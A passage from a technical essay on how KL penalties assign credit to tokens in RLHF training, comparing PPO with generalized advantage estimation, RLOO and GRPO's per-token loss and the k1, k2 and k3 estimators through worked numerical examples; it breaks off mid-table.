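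At $\lambda = 0$, a token's weight is its own surprise. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's later predictions cancel, so the weight is the observed rewards from the token onwards minus the critic's prediction just before the token, which serves only as a baseline. If the discount is also 1, as in *AlpacaFarm*, the KL part of the weight is exactly the future cost, apart from that baseline.

With a discount of 1 and a lambda of 0.95, a surprise 20 tokens later counts for 36% of its size, and one 100 tokens later for 0.6%. A surprise at the last token would count at the first token for 31% of its size in the 24-token continuations that Ziegler and colleagues trained on, 9% in a 48-token summary, and almost nothing in a 1,000-token response.

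### A five-token response

The table below shows only the KL part of each token's weight, for a five-token response with the listed log-ratios and a $\beta$ of 0.1. The "One action" column applies the whole response's penalty to every token. The two columns on the right use generalized advantage estimation with a discount of 1 and a critic that always outputs zero.

| Token | Log-ratio | One action | Future cost | λ = 0.95, zero critic | λ = 0, zero critic |
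|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.214 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.23 | −0.215 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | −0.24 | −0.23 | −0.226 | −0.20 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.24 | −0.03 | −0.028 | +0.02 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.050 | −0.05 |

In this response, the policy differs from the reference model mainly at token 3, which it makes about seven times as likely. The policy makes token 4 less likely than the reference model does, so that token's own entry is a small bonus.

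Weighting each token's log-probability gradient by the penalty for the whole response gives the same expected gradient as weighting it by the penalty from that token onward, because the penalties for earlier tokens cancel on average. At token 4 the two weights differ by −0.21, the penalty for tokens 1 to 3, which would have been the same for any other fourth token.

The cancellation is imperfect with a limited number of samples. Suppose the policy is choosing between two equally likely tokens at position 4. In the gradient for one token's logit (the score from which the model computes its probability), the −0.21 contributes −0.105 when the policy samples that token and +0.105 when it samples the other. If 100 responses shared this prefix, the mean of these contributions would typically differ from zero by about 0.01. The −0.03 that belongs to token 4 contributes only 0.015 in magnitude per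 sample, so the irrelevant −0.21 can leave an error almost as large as the relevant contribution. In longer responses, the gradient terms for the last tokens include more past penalties.

With a zero critic and a lambda of 0.95, the advantage estimate leaves out about a tenth of the future penalty at token 1 and almost none at token 3, which hardly matters over five tokens. With a lambda of zero, only the local penalty remains. Generalized advantage estimation can therefore produce anything from the local penalty to the full future penalty, but the horizon depends on lambda alone only when the critic is zero.

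### What the critic adds to the horizon

Collecting the predictions in the formula for $w_t$ shows what a real critic adds. With a discount of 1,

$$w_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k r_{t+k} + (1-\lambda) \sum_{k \ge 1} \lambda^{k-1}\, \hat V(y_{<t+k}) - \hat V(y_{<t})$$

where the sums stop at the end of the response. Take a penalty $k$ tokens ahead. It enters the first sum with weight $\lambda^k$. An exact critic also includes it in every prediction up to that point, and the weights of those predictions add up to $1 - \lambda^k$. The two shares make 1, so the penalty counts in full at any distance. With a lambda of 0.95 and a penalty 100 tokens ahead, 0.6% of the charge comes from observation and 99.4% from the critic.

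The two-token tree from the previous section shows this at its most extreme. At the optimal policy, an exact critic outputs 0.863 at the start, 0.540 after A and 0.931 after B. If lambda is zero, the first token's weight includes nothing that happened later. A has a log-ratio of −3.23, which gives it a bonus of 0.323, so its surprise is $0.323 + 0.540 - 0.863 = 0$. B's surprise is $-0.067 + 0.931 - 0.863$, which is also zero, up to rounding. Neither token gets a push, as it should be at the optimum. The penalty on the second token still counts when lambda is zero, because the critic's outputs after A and B already contain it. A critic that outputs zero would leave only the local penalty, which pushes towards A.

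If the critic is inaccurate, a word can escape most of a later penalty it leads to, or be penalized for one that never comes. Suppose an opening word always leads to a departure of 3 nats 100 tokens later. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the penalty is 0.3. If the critic predicts none of this penalty after the opening word, the word is penalized by only 0.002, because a correction made 100 tokens later reaches it at 0.6% of its size. If the critic predicts half the penalty, the word is penalized by 0.151. If the critic wrongly predicts the full penalty after a harmless opening word, that word is penalized by 0.298, because the later correction shrinks by the same factor.

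Stiennon and colleagues and InstructGPT both started the critic as a copy of the reward model, which had not been trained to predict KL penalties. This does no harm at first, because the policy still equals the reference model and there are no penalties to predict. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the critic has to learn which prefixes lead to departures while the policy keeps changing. InstructGPT made this harder by using a critic with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, including the one with 175 billion.

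### Longer responses

The critic's task is much harder when a model reasons at length before answering. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With a lambda of 0.95 and a critic copied from a reward model, responses became much shorter early in training, and accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) ended at 5.6%.

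They trace the failure to the critic. A reward model learns to score complete responses, and it tends to score a partial response lower the more of it is missing. Used as a critic, it predicts too little reward at the beginning. Its prediction then rises as the text grows, which produces a positive prediction error at almost every token. Early tokens have more of these errors ahead of them, so they get larger weights, and training favours short responses.

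Their method, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on responses from a frozen policy until its predictions are reasonably accurate. It also uses separate values of lambda for the critic's training targets and the policy's token weights. The critic's lambda is set to 1, so at every prefix the critic learns from the reward actually received. With a lambda of 0.95, the weight on the final reward would shrink by 5% for each token further back, and at prefixes thousands of tokens from the end the critic would learn mainly from its own later predictions.

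With both changes and a limit of 8,000 tokens, accuracy on AIME rose to 41.9%, against 35.8% for GRPO. Yuan and colleagues then varied the policy's lambda and kept the critic's at 1:

| Lambda for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.0 | 29.4% |

The setting that takes its credit entirely from observed rewards did worst. A lambda of 0.99 did 12.5 points better, even though it gives a final reward 1,000 tokens away a direct weight of only about 0.004%. Nearly all the long-range credit must therefore have come through the critic. This is good evidence that a well-trained critic can carry credit across a long response, and that the noise reduction it provides is useful.

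Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, built on VC-PPO and tied the policy's lambda to the length $l$ of the response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\, l}$$

The factors $\lambda^k$ then add up to about 5% of the response length. This makes $\lambda$ 0.80 for a response of 100 tokens, 0.95 for 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. Compared with the usual setting, the advantage estimates depend more on the critic for short responses and less for long ones.

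The complete method in *VAPO* scored 60 on AIME 2024. It scored 45 without the length-dependent lambda, 33 without the separate lambda for the critic, and 11 without the critic's pretraining, while plain PPO scored 5. Three runs of the complete method all peaked at 60 or 61. The ablation without a separate lambda seems to use a different lambda for the critic in *VAPO* than in VC-PPO. *VAPO* attributes the drop to a reward signal that decays as it propagates backward, which points to a lambda below 1 for the critic. In VC-PPO, the corresponding run has the same AIME score as the run with the policy's lambda at 1, which suggests a lambda of 1 for both the policy and the critic.

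Even with the length-dependent lambda, a final reward has almost no direct effect on the first tokens. A surprise that comes 5% of the response length after a token is weighted at about 37% in that token's credit. For the first token, a surprise at the end of the response is weighted at about two billionths, and this weight is nearly the same for all long responses. The formula lets observed rewards count over a longer stretch of tokens, but carrying credit across the whole response still depends on the critic.

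These experiments measured how credit for the reward was assigned. Yuan and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero, reasoning that a model cannot exploit a rule-based reward the way it can exploit a reward model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), VAPO includes the penalty in its token rewards, but *VAPO* does not list a KL coefficient in its training details or include an ablation that varies it.

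KL penalties pass through the same formula, so they also fade with distance. But pretraining the critic on a frozen copy of the initial policy doesn't train it to predict penalties for later departures from the reference model, because the initial policy normally is the reference model and every log-ratio is zero. Early in a run, the KL part of an early token's weight is therefore probably closer to the zero-critic columns of the five-token table than it is later on. Neither paper measures how well a critic predicts KL penalties.

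### The whole response as one action

REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, is a simpler alternative that needs no critic. It multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by the reward that followed. Researchers long considered it too noisy for large problems. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that noise is less of a problem in RLHF, where the policy starts as a capable model and the prompt narrows its choices further. They treated a complete response as one action, with one reward and one weight.

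Their main variant is REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). The policy writes $K$ responses to the same prompt, and each response's baseline is the average reward of the others:

$$w_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \ne i} R_j, \qquad R_i = r(x, y_i) - \beta \sum_{t} \ell_{i,t}$$

Every token of response $i$ gets the weight $w_i$. Leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the gradient unbiased. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), the reward $R$ already includes the penalty, so the baseline also includes the other responses' penalties. Suppose three other responses to the same prompt have KL totals of 1.0, 1.8 and 2.0 nats, an average of 1.6, while the five-token response has a total of 2.4. Subtracting the baseline then changes the KL part of the five-token response's weight from −0.24 to −0.08 on every token.

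RLOO penalizes a response for departing further from the reference model than the others in its group. The total penalty tends to grow with length, so longer responses are usually penalized more. The baseline removes the part of the penalty that all responses share, but each token's weight still includes the penalties of the tokens before it. Those earlier penalties only add noise, so on average a token gets credit over the rest of the response, as when only future penalties are counted. Dividing the weights by the group's standard deviation as well, as GRPO does, can make training collapse when the penalty is in the reward.

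In the experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues, even plain REINFORCE did better than PPO, and RLOO did better than PPO, DPO and RAFT (a method that fine-tunes on the best of several samples). These results show that token-level credit from a critic is not necessary for good scores in this setting. But PPO also differed in its critic and its clipping, so the comparison doesn't show that a single KL penalty per response is better than a penalty per token. *Back to Basics* also states that it did not explore the leave-one-out baseline with single tokens as actions. It leaves aside over-optimization of the reward model, the main problem the KL penalty is meant to prevent, and its win rates come from a language model acting as judge.

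### Tool output in multi-turn tasks

In a multi-turn task, the policy writes a command or a search query, a program returns some text, and the policy continues from there, so the context includes tokens that the policy did not choose. The probability of the whole episode is the product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Lambert's derivation of the policy gradient shows that the environment's probabilities drop out because they don't depend on the policy's parameters, so only the tokens the policy wrote contribute to the gradient.

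The environment also contributes no term to the KL penalty. A tool returns a given text with the same probability whether the policy or the reference model wrote the query, so that probability cancels in the episode's log-ratio. The log-ratio is therefore a sum over the policy's own tokens.

Training code has to leave tool output out of both the loss and the KL rewards. Both models can compute probabilities for tool output, and these usually differ, so its log-ratios will affect the KL rewards unless the code excludes them. Suppose token 3 in the five-token response had come from a tool. The correct weights for the first two tokens would then be −0.04 and −0.03. If the code excluded token 3 from the loss but still added its log-ratio to the rewards, those weights would be −0.24 and −0.23, six to eight times too large. Averaged over what the tool returns, this false penalty is positive when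 the policy predicts the tool's output better than the reference model does. Training would then discourage queries simply because the policy has become better at predicting their results.

Even when tool output is left out, later penalties affect the credit given to the tokens before it. If a query tends to bring back pages after which the policy departs from the reference model, the penalties for those departures reduce the query's credit, even if they come several turns later. Chance variation in what the tool returns also makes each episode's estimate noisier, though it averages out over many episodes.

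If lambda is 0.95 and the code steps through the tool output one token at a time, a result of 200 tokens multiplies the direct weight of everything after it by $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.004%. The code can instead treat the entire output as part of the move from one of the policy's tokens to the next, so that the output's length has no effect. A lambda of 1 also avoids the problem, but adds noise.

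Lambert suggests that discounting could become relevant again for agents, whose tool calls are separate decisions with their own long-term consequences. An accurate critic can make up for a low lambda but not for a low discount, so it matters a great deal whether the discount applies per token or per turn. With a discount of 0.99 per token, a KL penalty 500 tokens later counts for 0.7% of its full value, while with the same discount per turn, a penalty three turns later counts for 97%. Training each turn as a separate episode would cut off credit at the end of the turn, so a tool call would not be penalized for departures from the reference model that follow its result.

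## Adding the penalty to the loss, as in GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops PPO's critic, which is usually about as large as the policy. It also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, the function that the training code differentiates, where each token has a separate penalty term. The reward still affects every token of a response, but the penalty on a token now depends only on that token's log-ratio.

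### The GRPO objective

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where it trained a model with 7 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics. For each prompt, the current policy writes a group of $G$ responses and a reward model scores them. The code then subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

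Every token of response $i$ gets this same advantage. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, the numerators are all zero and only the KL term pushes the policy. The full objective is

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i,t} \frac{C_{i,t} - \beta\, k_{i,t}}{G\, T_i}\right], \qquad C_{i,t} = \min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big]$$

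Here $T_i$ is the length of response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the old policy that generated the responses. The clipping works as in PPO. The term $k_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference model at position $t$ alone.

*DeepSeekMath* moves the penalty into the loss to keep the advantage simple to calculate. Its training run sampled 64 responses of up to 1,024 tokens for each question, with a $\beta$ of 0.04 and one update per batch. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used GRPO to train a model that reasons at length before answering. It sampled 16 responses per question, set $\beta$ to 0.001, and allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens, later raised to 65,536. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

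The reward and the penalty have different horizons because they enter the gradient in different ways. The advantage is a constant that multiplies the probability ratio, so differentiating the product gives $A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. This is the standard policy gradient, in which a token's weight can include anything that happened later. The KL term is a function of the policy's probability for one sampled token. The tokens before it are fixed data from the old policy, so differentiation can only change the probability of that token at that prefix. *DeepSeekMath* works out the resulting weight, which in the present notation is

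$$w_{i,t} = \frac{1}{T_i}\Big[A_i - \beta\big(1 - e^{-\ell_{i,t}}\big)\Big]$$

The penalty on each token depends only on that token's log-ratio. For small log-ratios, the penalty is close to $\beta \ell_{i,t}$. For larger ones, it differs from $\beta \ell_{i,t}$ because GRPO uses the k3 formula for $k_{i,t}$. The rest of this section assumes a penalty of exactly $\beta \ell_t$, so that only the horizon differs from the earlier examples.

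*DeepSeekMath* also tried rewarding each reasoning step. There, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for all steps that end at or after it. This makes the advantage a return-to-go over rewards, but each token's KL term still covers only that token.

*DeepSeek-R1* writes its KL formula with the probability of the whole response. Taken literally, the formula would give every token the same KL weight. But Zhang and Ba count the paper among the works that made token-level penalties popular, and Tang and Munos also cite it as an example of such a loss.

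Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the penalty relative to the reward. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Yao and colleagues show that the reward part of GRPO follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer. This gradient is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the gradient of $p$ itself. The KL term doesn't get this factor, so the balance between the two shifts as if $\beta$ were multiplied by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A $\beta$ of 0.04 acts like 0.02 on a question that the policy answers correctly half the time, and like 0.004 on one that it answers correctly 99% of the time.

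### The local part and the future part

Tang and Munos split the gradient of a response's KL divergence in two:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]}_{\text{local part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\sum_{s>t} \ell_s\Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]}_{\text{future part}}$$

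A per-token loss gives at most the local part of the KL gradient, which treats the prefixes as fixed. It omits the future part, which accounts for how changing the policy changes which prefixes occur.

The table uses the same five-token response as the previous section, with a $\beta$ of 0.1. Suppose this response is correct, as are half of the responses in its group. Its advantage is then $(1 - 0.5)/0.5 = 1$. The weights are not divided by response length.

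| Token | Log-ratio | Local part of the penalty | Future part of the penalty | Weight with the local part | Weight with both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.23 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.23 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 2.0 | −0.20 | −0.03 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 4 | −0.2 | +0.02 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With a local penalty, the first two tokens keep almost their full reward, even though a large departure follows them. PPO with a lambda of zero and a critic that always outputs zero gives the same local penalties, but it also gives the final reward only to the last token. A good critic could supply the missing credit in PPO, but GRPO has no critic, and its group average is a single number for the whole response.

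A more precise estimate of the local part still omits a token's effect on later prefixes. Tang and Munos point out that this is true even when training code computes the KL divergence at a prefix exactly, by summing over the whole vocabulary. Sampling more responses only makes the estimate of the local part more precise.

Old samples cause a separate problem. *DeepSeek-R1* splits each batch of 8,192 responses into 16 smaller batches and makes one update on each, so by the last update the policy has changed 15 times since it generated the responses. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ corrects the reward term for this change, but GRPO doesn't apply it to the KL term. Applying it there would fix the mismatch between the policies, but Yao and colleagues note that it would not add the missing future part, which a local loss omits even when every sample is fresh.

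The future part is small when the policy has barely moved. The local part grows in proportion to the log-ratios, while the future part depends on the average KL divergence at later tokens, which starts much smaller but grows faster as the policy drifts. Suppose the reference model is split 50/50 between two tokens and the policy is split 55/45. The log-ratios are about 0.10 and −0.11, but the divergence, their average under the policy, is only 0.005. At 60/40, the log-ratios roughly double and the divergence quadruples to 0.020. The future part also adds up over many tokens. In distillation runs by Tang and Munos, where the two models started far apart, the full gradient reduced the divergence faster than the local part alone did.

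### When the reward and the loss give the same gradient

A theorem in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all this. It proves that when the samples come from the current policy, putting k1 (the log-ratio) in the reward gives the same expected gradient as putting k2 (half the square of the log-ratio) in the loss. The paper concludes that the two methods are interchangeable.

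The theorem is correct, but it treats the whole response as a single action, as a footnote in the paper explains. The log-ratio in it is therefore that of the complete response, $\sum_t \ell_t$. Differentiating half its square gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \frac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_{t} \ell_t\Big)^2 = \Big(\sum_{s} \ell_s\Big) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

so every token gets the log-ratio of the entire response as its penalty weight. The past terms average out and leave the future cost, as they do when the penalty is in the reward.

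GRPO-style code usually applies the formula to each token and adds up the results. The square of a sum is not the sum of the squares:

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_t \ell_t\Big)^2 = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \ell_t^2 + \sum_{s<t} \ell_s \ell_t$$

A token-level k2 loss keeps only the first term on the right, whose gradient is the exact local penalty. It drops the cross terms, which contain the future part. Differentiating $\ell_s \ell_t$, where $s$ comes before $t$, gives the earlier token a weight of $\ell_t$ and the later token a weight of $\ell_s$. The weight $\ell_t$ is a future penalty, while $\ell_s$ is a past penalty whose contribution to the gradient averages to zero. In the five-token response, half the square of the total log-ratio is 2.88. Half the sum of the squared per-token log-ratios is 2.15, and the cross terms make up the other 0.73.

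Moving the penalty from PPO's reward to a per-token k2 loss shrinks the horizon from the rest of the response to zero. A developer who read the theorem as a statement about tokens might make this change and expect no difference. The main experiments of Liu and colleagues do not test this change, because they only compare formulas within the loss.

### Where a local penalty leads

With a local penalty, the policy settles at a point that has a simple formula but isn't the optimum of the full objective. The derivation adapts one that O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues gave in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (2016) for an entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices. They note that many of their results carry over to a KL penalty with minor changes.

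Take one prefix, and let $q(v)$ be the plain expected reward if the next token is $v$ and the policy writes the rest. "Plain" means that no KL penalty is subtracted. The average update at this prefix is

$$\sum_v \pi(v)\left[q(v) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}\right] \nabla_\theta \log \pi(v)$$

It is zero if the expression in brackets has the same value for every token, because a constant acts as a baseline. If the policy can adjust its probabilities at each prefix independently, this is also the only way for the update to be zero. Setting the bracket equal to a constant and solving for $\pi$ gives

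$$\pi(v) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\, e^{q(v)/\beta}}{\sum_u \pi_{\text{ref}}(u)\, e^{q(u)/\beta}}$$

The optimal policy for the full objective has the same form, but replaces $q(v)$ with the soft value, which, unlike $q(v)$, subtracts the KL penalties on all later tokens. The derivation ignores GRPO's divisions by standard deviation and response length. The first would rescale $\beta$ for each prompt, and the second would change the result if responses differed in length.

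In the two-token tree, the reference model picks A or B with equal probability, then picks the rewarded token 1% of the time after A and 50% of the time after B. As before, $\beta$ is 0.1. Nothing follows the second token, so a local penalty gives the exact optimum there, and the policy picks the rewarded token 99.55% of the time after A and 99.995% of the time after B. These are also the expected rewards for choosing A and B, with no KL penalty subtracted. They differ by only 0.0044, so B ends up $e^{0.044} = 1.045$ times as likely as A. The figures below are an original calculation, not a published result.

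| | Reference model | Local penalty | Full objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 50% | 48.9% | 2.0% |
| KL at the first token (nats) | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.60 |
| KL at the second token (nats) | 0 | 2.58 | 0.77 |
| Total KL (nats) | 0 | 2.58 | 1.37 |
| Expected reward | 0.255 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Reward minus penalty | 0.255 | 0.740 | 0.863 |

The optimal policy diverges from the reference model by 0.60 nats at the first token, which saves 1.81 nats at the second. A local penalty discourages the early divergence but gives no credit for the later saving, so a policy trained with it has almost twice the optimal policy's total KL divergence. That policy still earns nearly all the reward, so accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. Its score of 0.740 is barely above the 0.735 it would reach by leaving the first token at 50/50 and optimizing only the second.

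Even with a smaller coefficient, the local penalty doesn't lead the policy to the right route. At a $\beta$ of 0.001, the value in *DeepSeek-R1*, the probability of A would be 50.0% with a local penalty and 2.0% at the optimum. But the difference in the objective would shrink to about 0.001, because KL would have little weight.

A local penalty can also make A too unlikely. With a $\beta$ of 1, the penalty is so strong that the policy picks the rewarded token only 2.7% of the time after A and 73% of the time after B. The second token now departs further from the reference model after B, by 0.11 nats compared with 0.01 after A. Under a local penalty, each route counts by its plain reward, whatever the later KL, so A gets a probability of 33.1%, slightly below the optimal 35.4%.

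The updates from a local penalty are not the gradient of any single objective. If they were, the second token's probabilities would have to affect the first token's update in the same way that the first token's probabilities affect the second token's update. In the tree, the penalty's push on the token after A is proportional to the probability of A, since that prefix occurs only when the policy picks A, but the penalty's push on the first token doesn't depend on the second token. The policy that training settles on resembles the outcome for a team in which a different person chooses each token, and everyone shares the reward but is penalized only for their own departure from the reference model.

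### The same distinction for entropy

This issue came up in research on games and robots before RLHF existed. Researchers usually kept a policy from becoming too predictable by rewarding its entropy. For a fixed number of actions, the entropy equals a constant minus the KL divergence from a uniform policy, so an entropy bonus is a KL penalty whose reference model picks every action with equal probability.

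*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways of encouraging entropy. The first raises entropy only at the current step, as in the method of O'Donoghue and colleagues. The second, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, also steers the policy towards situations in which it will have high entropy later. Only the second maximizes the entropy of the whole sequence of actions.

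Suppose a robot can turn left into a corridor with one exit or right into a hall with 100 exits, and every exit earns the same reward. A bonus for current entropy alone leaves the robot equally likely to turn left or right. If the bonus also counts later entropy, all 101 routes become equally likely, and the robot turns right about 99% of the time. Similarly, in the two-token tree, B leads to the reward far more often under the reference model, and only a penalty that counts later tokens accounts for this.

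Whether future entropy should count depends on the purpose of the bonus. Haarnoja and colleagues wanted robots to learn many ways of doing a task so that they could later adapt to a more specific task. A bonus meant only to keep the policy exploring can work by counting only the entropy at the current step.

*Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) makes the same distinction for a KL penalty. It defines the full-horizon value of an action as the expected reward minus all later KL penalties. On Atari games, versions that included these later penalties did as well as the standard versions, which use only a local term, or slightly better. A local term can therefore perform well on the task even though its updates don't follow the gradient of the full objective. But the reference policy in these experiments was uniform, so they provide little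 evidence about how far a language model will drift from a trained reference policy.

### Reasons to keep the penalty local

The *DeepSeek-R1* report argues that the cumulative penalty in PPO may limit response length, because every additional token adds to the expected total. The argument is sound. If each token departs from the reference model by 0.01 nats on average, another 10,000 tokens add 100 nats. With a $\beta$ of 0.04, that is a penalty of 4, while the reward for a correct answer is only 1. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, the penalty is 0.1, which is modest but could still matter if the extra reasoning rarely changes the answer. With a local penalty, the choice between stopping and continuing depends on the next token's log-ratio but not on later penalties.

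The full objective includes this effect on length, so removing it changes the goal of training. That may be reasonable when the aim is long reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* also compares PPO and GRPO on competition mathematics. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a lambda of 0.95 but came close with a lambda of 1. The two algorithms also differ in how they compute the advantage, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the penalty is placed.

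Zhang and Ba defend the local penalty on similar grounds. They report that including the future part doesn't help in reasoning and agent tasks, where responses are long and rewards are reliable. A reliable reward weakens one argument for a strong penalty, because the policy has less reward error to exploit.

Noise is another likely reason. Suppose 1,000 tokens follow a choice, and at each one the policy gives two options probabilities of 55% and 45%, while the reference model gives each 50%. The sum of the tokens' log-ratios averages 5.0 nats, with a standard deviation of 3.2. If a different choice reduced the average by a tenth, the difference would be 0.5 nats. We would need about 80 responses for each choice just to bring the standard error down to the size of that difference. *DeepSeek-R1* sampled 16 responses per question. Training updates the same parameters on every question, so it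 can combine evidence from many questions, but only if similar early choices have similar consequences.

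## Choosing the estimator

The examples so far gave each token a penalty of $\beta$ times its own log-ratio. DeepSeek's published version of GRPO uses a different formula, and training libraries offer several. Each formula estimates the KL divergence at a prefix from the single token that the policy sampled there. The choice of formula affects how strongly each token is penalized for its own log-ratio, while the horizon still depends on whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss. Of the common combinations of formula and placement, one applies no penalty on average, and another can push token probabilities further from the reference model's.

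### Three formulas for one token

The exact divergence at a prefix is a sum over the whole vocabulary, but training code usually keeps only the probabilities of the sampled token. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, explained why half the squared log-ratio is a good but biased estimate, and how to remove the bias while keeping the noise low. Together with the log-ratio itself, this gives three estimators:

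$$k_1 = \ell_t, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell_t^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-\ell_t} - 1 + \ell_t$$

The average of k1 under the policy is the KL divergence, though *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that an average over a limited number of samples can be negative.

k3 adds the term $e^{-\ell_t} - 1$ to k1. Since $e^{-\ell_t}$ is the reference probability divided by the policy's, its average under the policy is $\sum_v \pi(v)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)/\pi(v) = 1$. The added term therefore averages to zero, and k3 has the same average as k1. k3 is also never negative, because $e^{-\ell_t}$ is always at least $1 - \ell_t$. k2 has a different average, which Yao and colleagues give as half the variance of the log-ratio plus half the square of the KL divergence.

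Suppose the reference model assigns 50% probability to each of two tokens. The table shows the average and standard deviation of each estimate for a policy close to the reference and for one far from it.

| | Policy at 60/40 | Policy at 99/1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact KL | 0.020 | 0.637 |
| k1 | 0.020 ± 0.199 | 0.637 ± 0.457 |
| k2 | 0.020 ± 0.004 | 0.307 ± 0.738 |
| k3 | 0.020 ± 0.005 | 0.637 ± 4.467 |

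k3 is about 36 times less noisy than k1 when the policy is close to the reference model, but almost ten times noisier when the policy is far from it, because the token that the policy now picks 1% of the time has a k3 of 45. For this reason, Liu and colleagues object to k3's reputation as the strictly better estimator. The variance of k3 can even be infinite if the policy gives almost no probability to tokens that the reference model still uses.

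### The right average and the right gradient

A good estimate of the KL divergence is useful for monitoring a run, but training uses the gradient, and an estimator with the right average can have the wrong gradient. The KL gradient has two parts because changing the policy changes both the estimate's value and which tokens the policy samples. Automatic differentiation of a loss captures only the change in the estimate's value.

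The gradient of $\ell_t$ is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, since the reference model is fixed. By the chain rule, the coefficient on that gradient is the derivative of the formula with respect to $\ell_t$. The token weight is the advantage minus $\beta$ times this coefficient.

| Estimator | Correct average? | Coefficient as a loss | What the average gradient reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
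| k1 | Yes | $1$ | Nothing |
| k2 | No | $\ell_t$ | KL at each prefix |
| k3 | Yes | $1 - e^{-\ell_t}$ | Forward KL at each prefix |

With k1, the reference model drops out of the gradient, so the penalty subtracts $\beta$ from every sampled token's weight, regardless of the token's probability under the reference model. Over many samples the effects cancel, because lowering the probability of one token raises the others, but in a finite batch they leave noise. With a $\beta$ of 1, a token with an advantage of 0.5 gets a weight of −0.5, so training pushes its probability down even though its advantage is positive.

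Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model for mathematics, with k1 in the loss and a $\beta$ of 0.5. The training looked almost identical to training without a penalty. Tang and Munos used the k1 loss to minimize the KL divergence alone on a simulated choice among 100 options. The divergence grew, probably because the noise made the parameters drift.

The k2 formula has the wrong average but, as the previous section showed, the right gradient for a local penalty.

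The k3 coefficient leads to the forward KL, the divergence with the two models swapped. At a fixed prefix, the constant 1 averages out, leaving

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v)\right]
&= -\sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v) \\
&= \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)
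\end{aligned}$$

The swap applies only to the next token. The policy still writes the prefixes, whereas the forward KL of a whole response would average over prefixes written by the reference model. Tang and Munos conclude that a per-token k3 loss doesn't follow even part of the gradient of a sequence-level divergence. (They call the swapped divergence the reverse KL, because it reverses their target. Most other papers call it the forward KL.)

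They also show that when k3 is used as a loss, its whole penalty comes from the term that Schulman added to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any number $c$ gives $\ell_t + c\,(e^{-\ell_t} - 1)$, which still has the KL divergence as its average. But the average gradient of this loss is $c$ times that of the forward KL, so $c$ acts as a second coefficient.

### How k3 moves pressure between tokens

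The k2 and k3 coefficients nearly agree for small log-ratios but separate quickly as the log-ratio grows in either direction.

| Log-ratio | k2 coefficient | k3 coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | −19.1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.72 |
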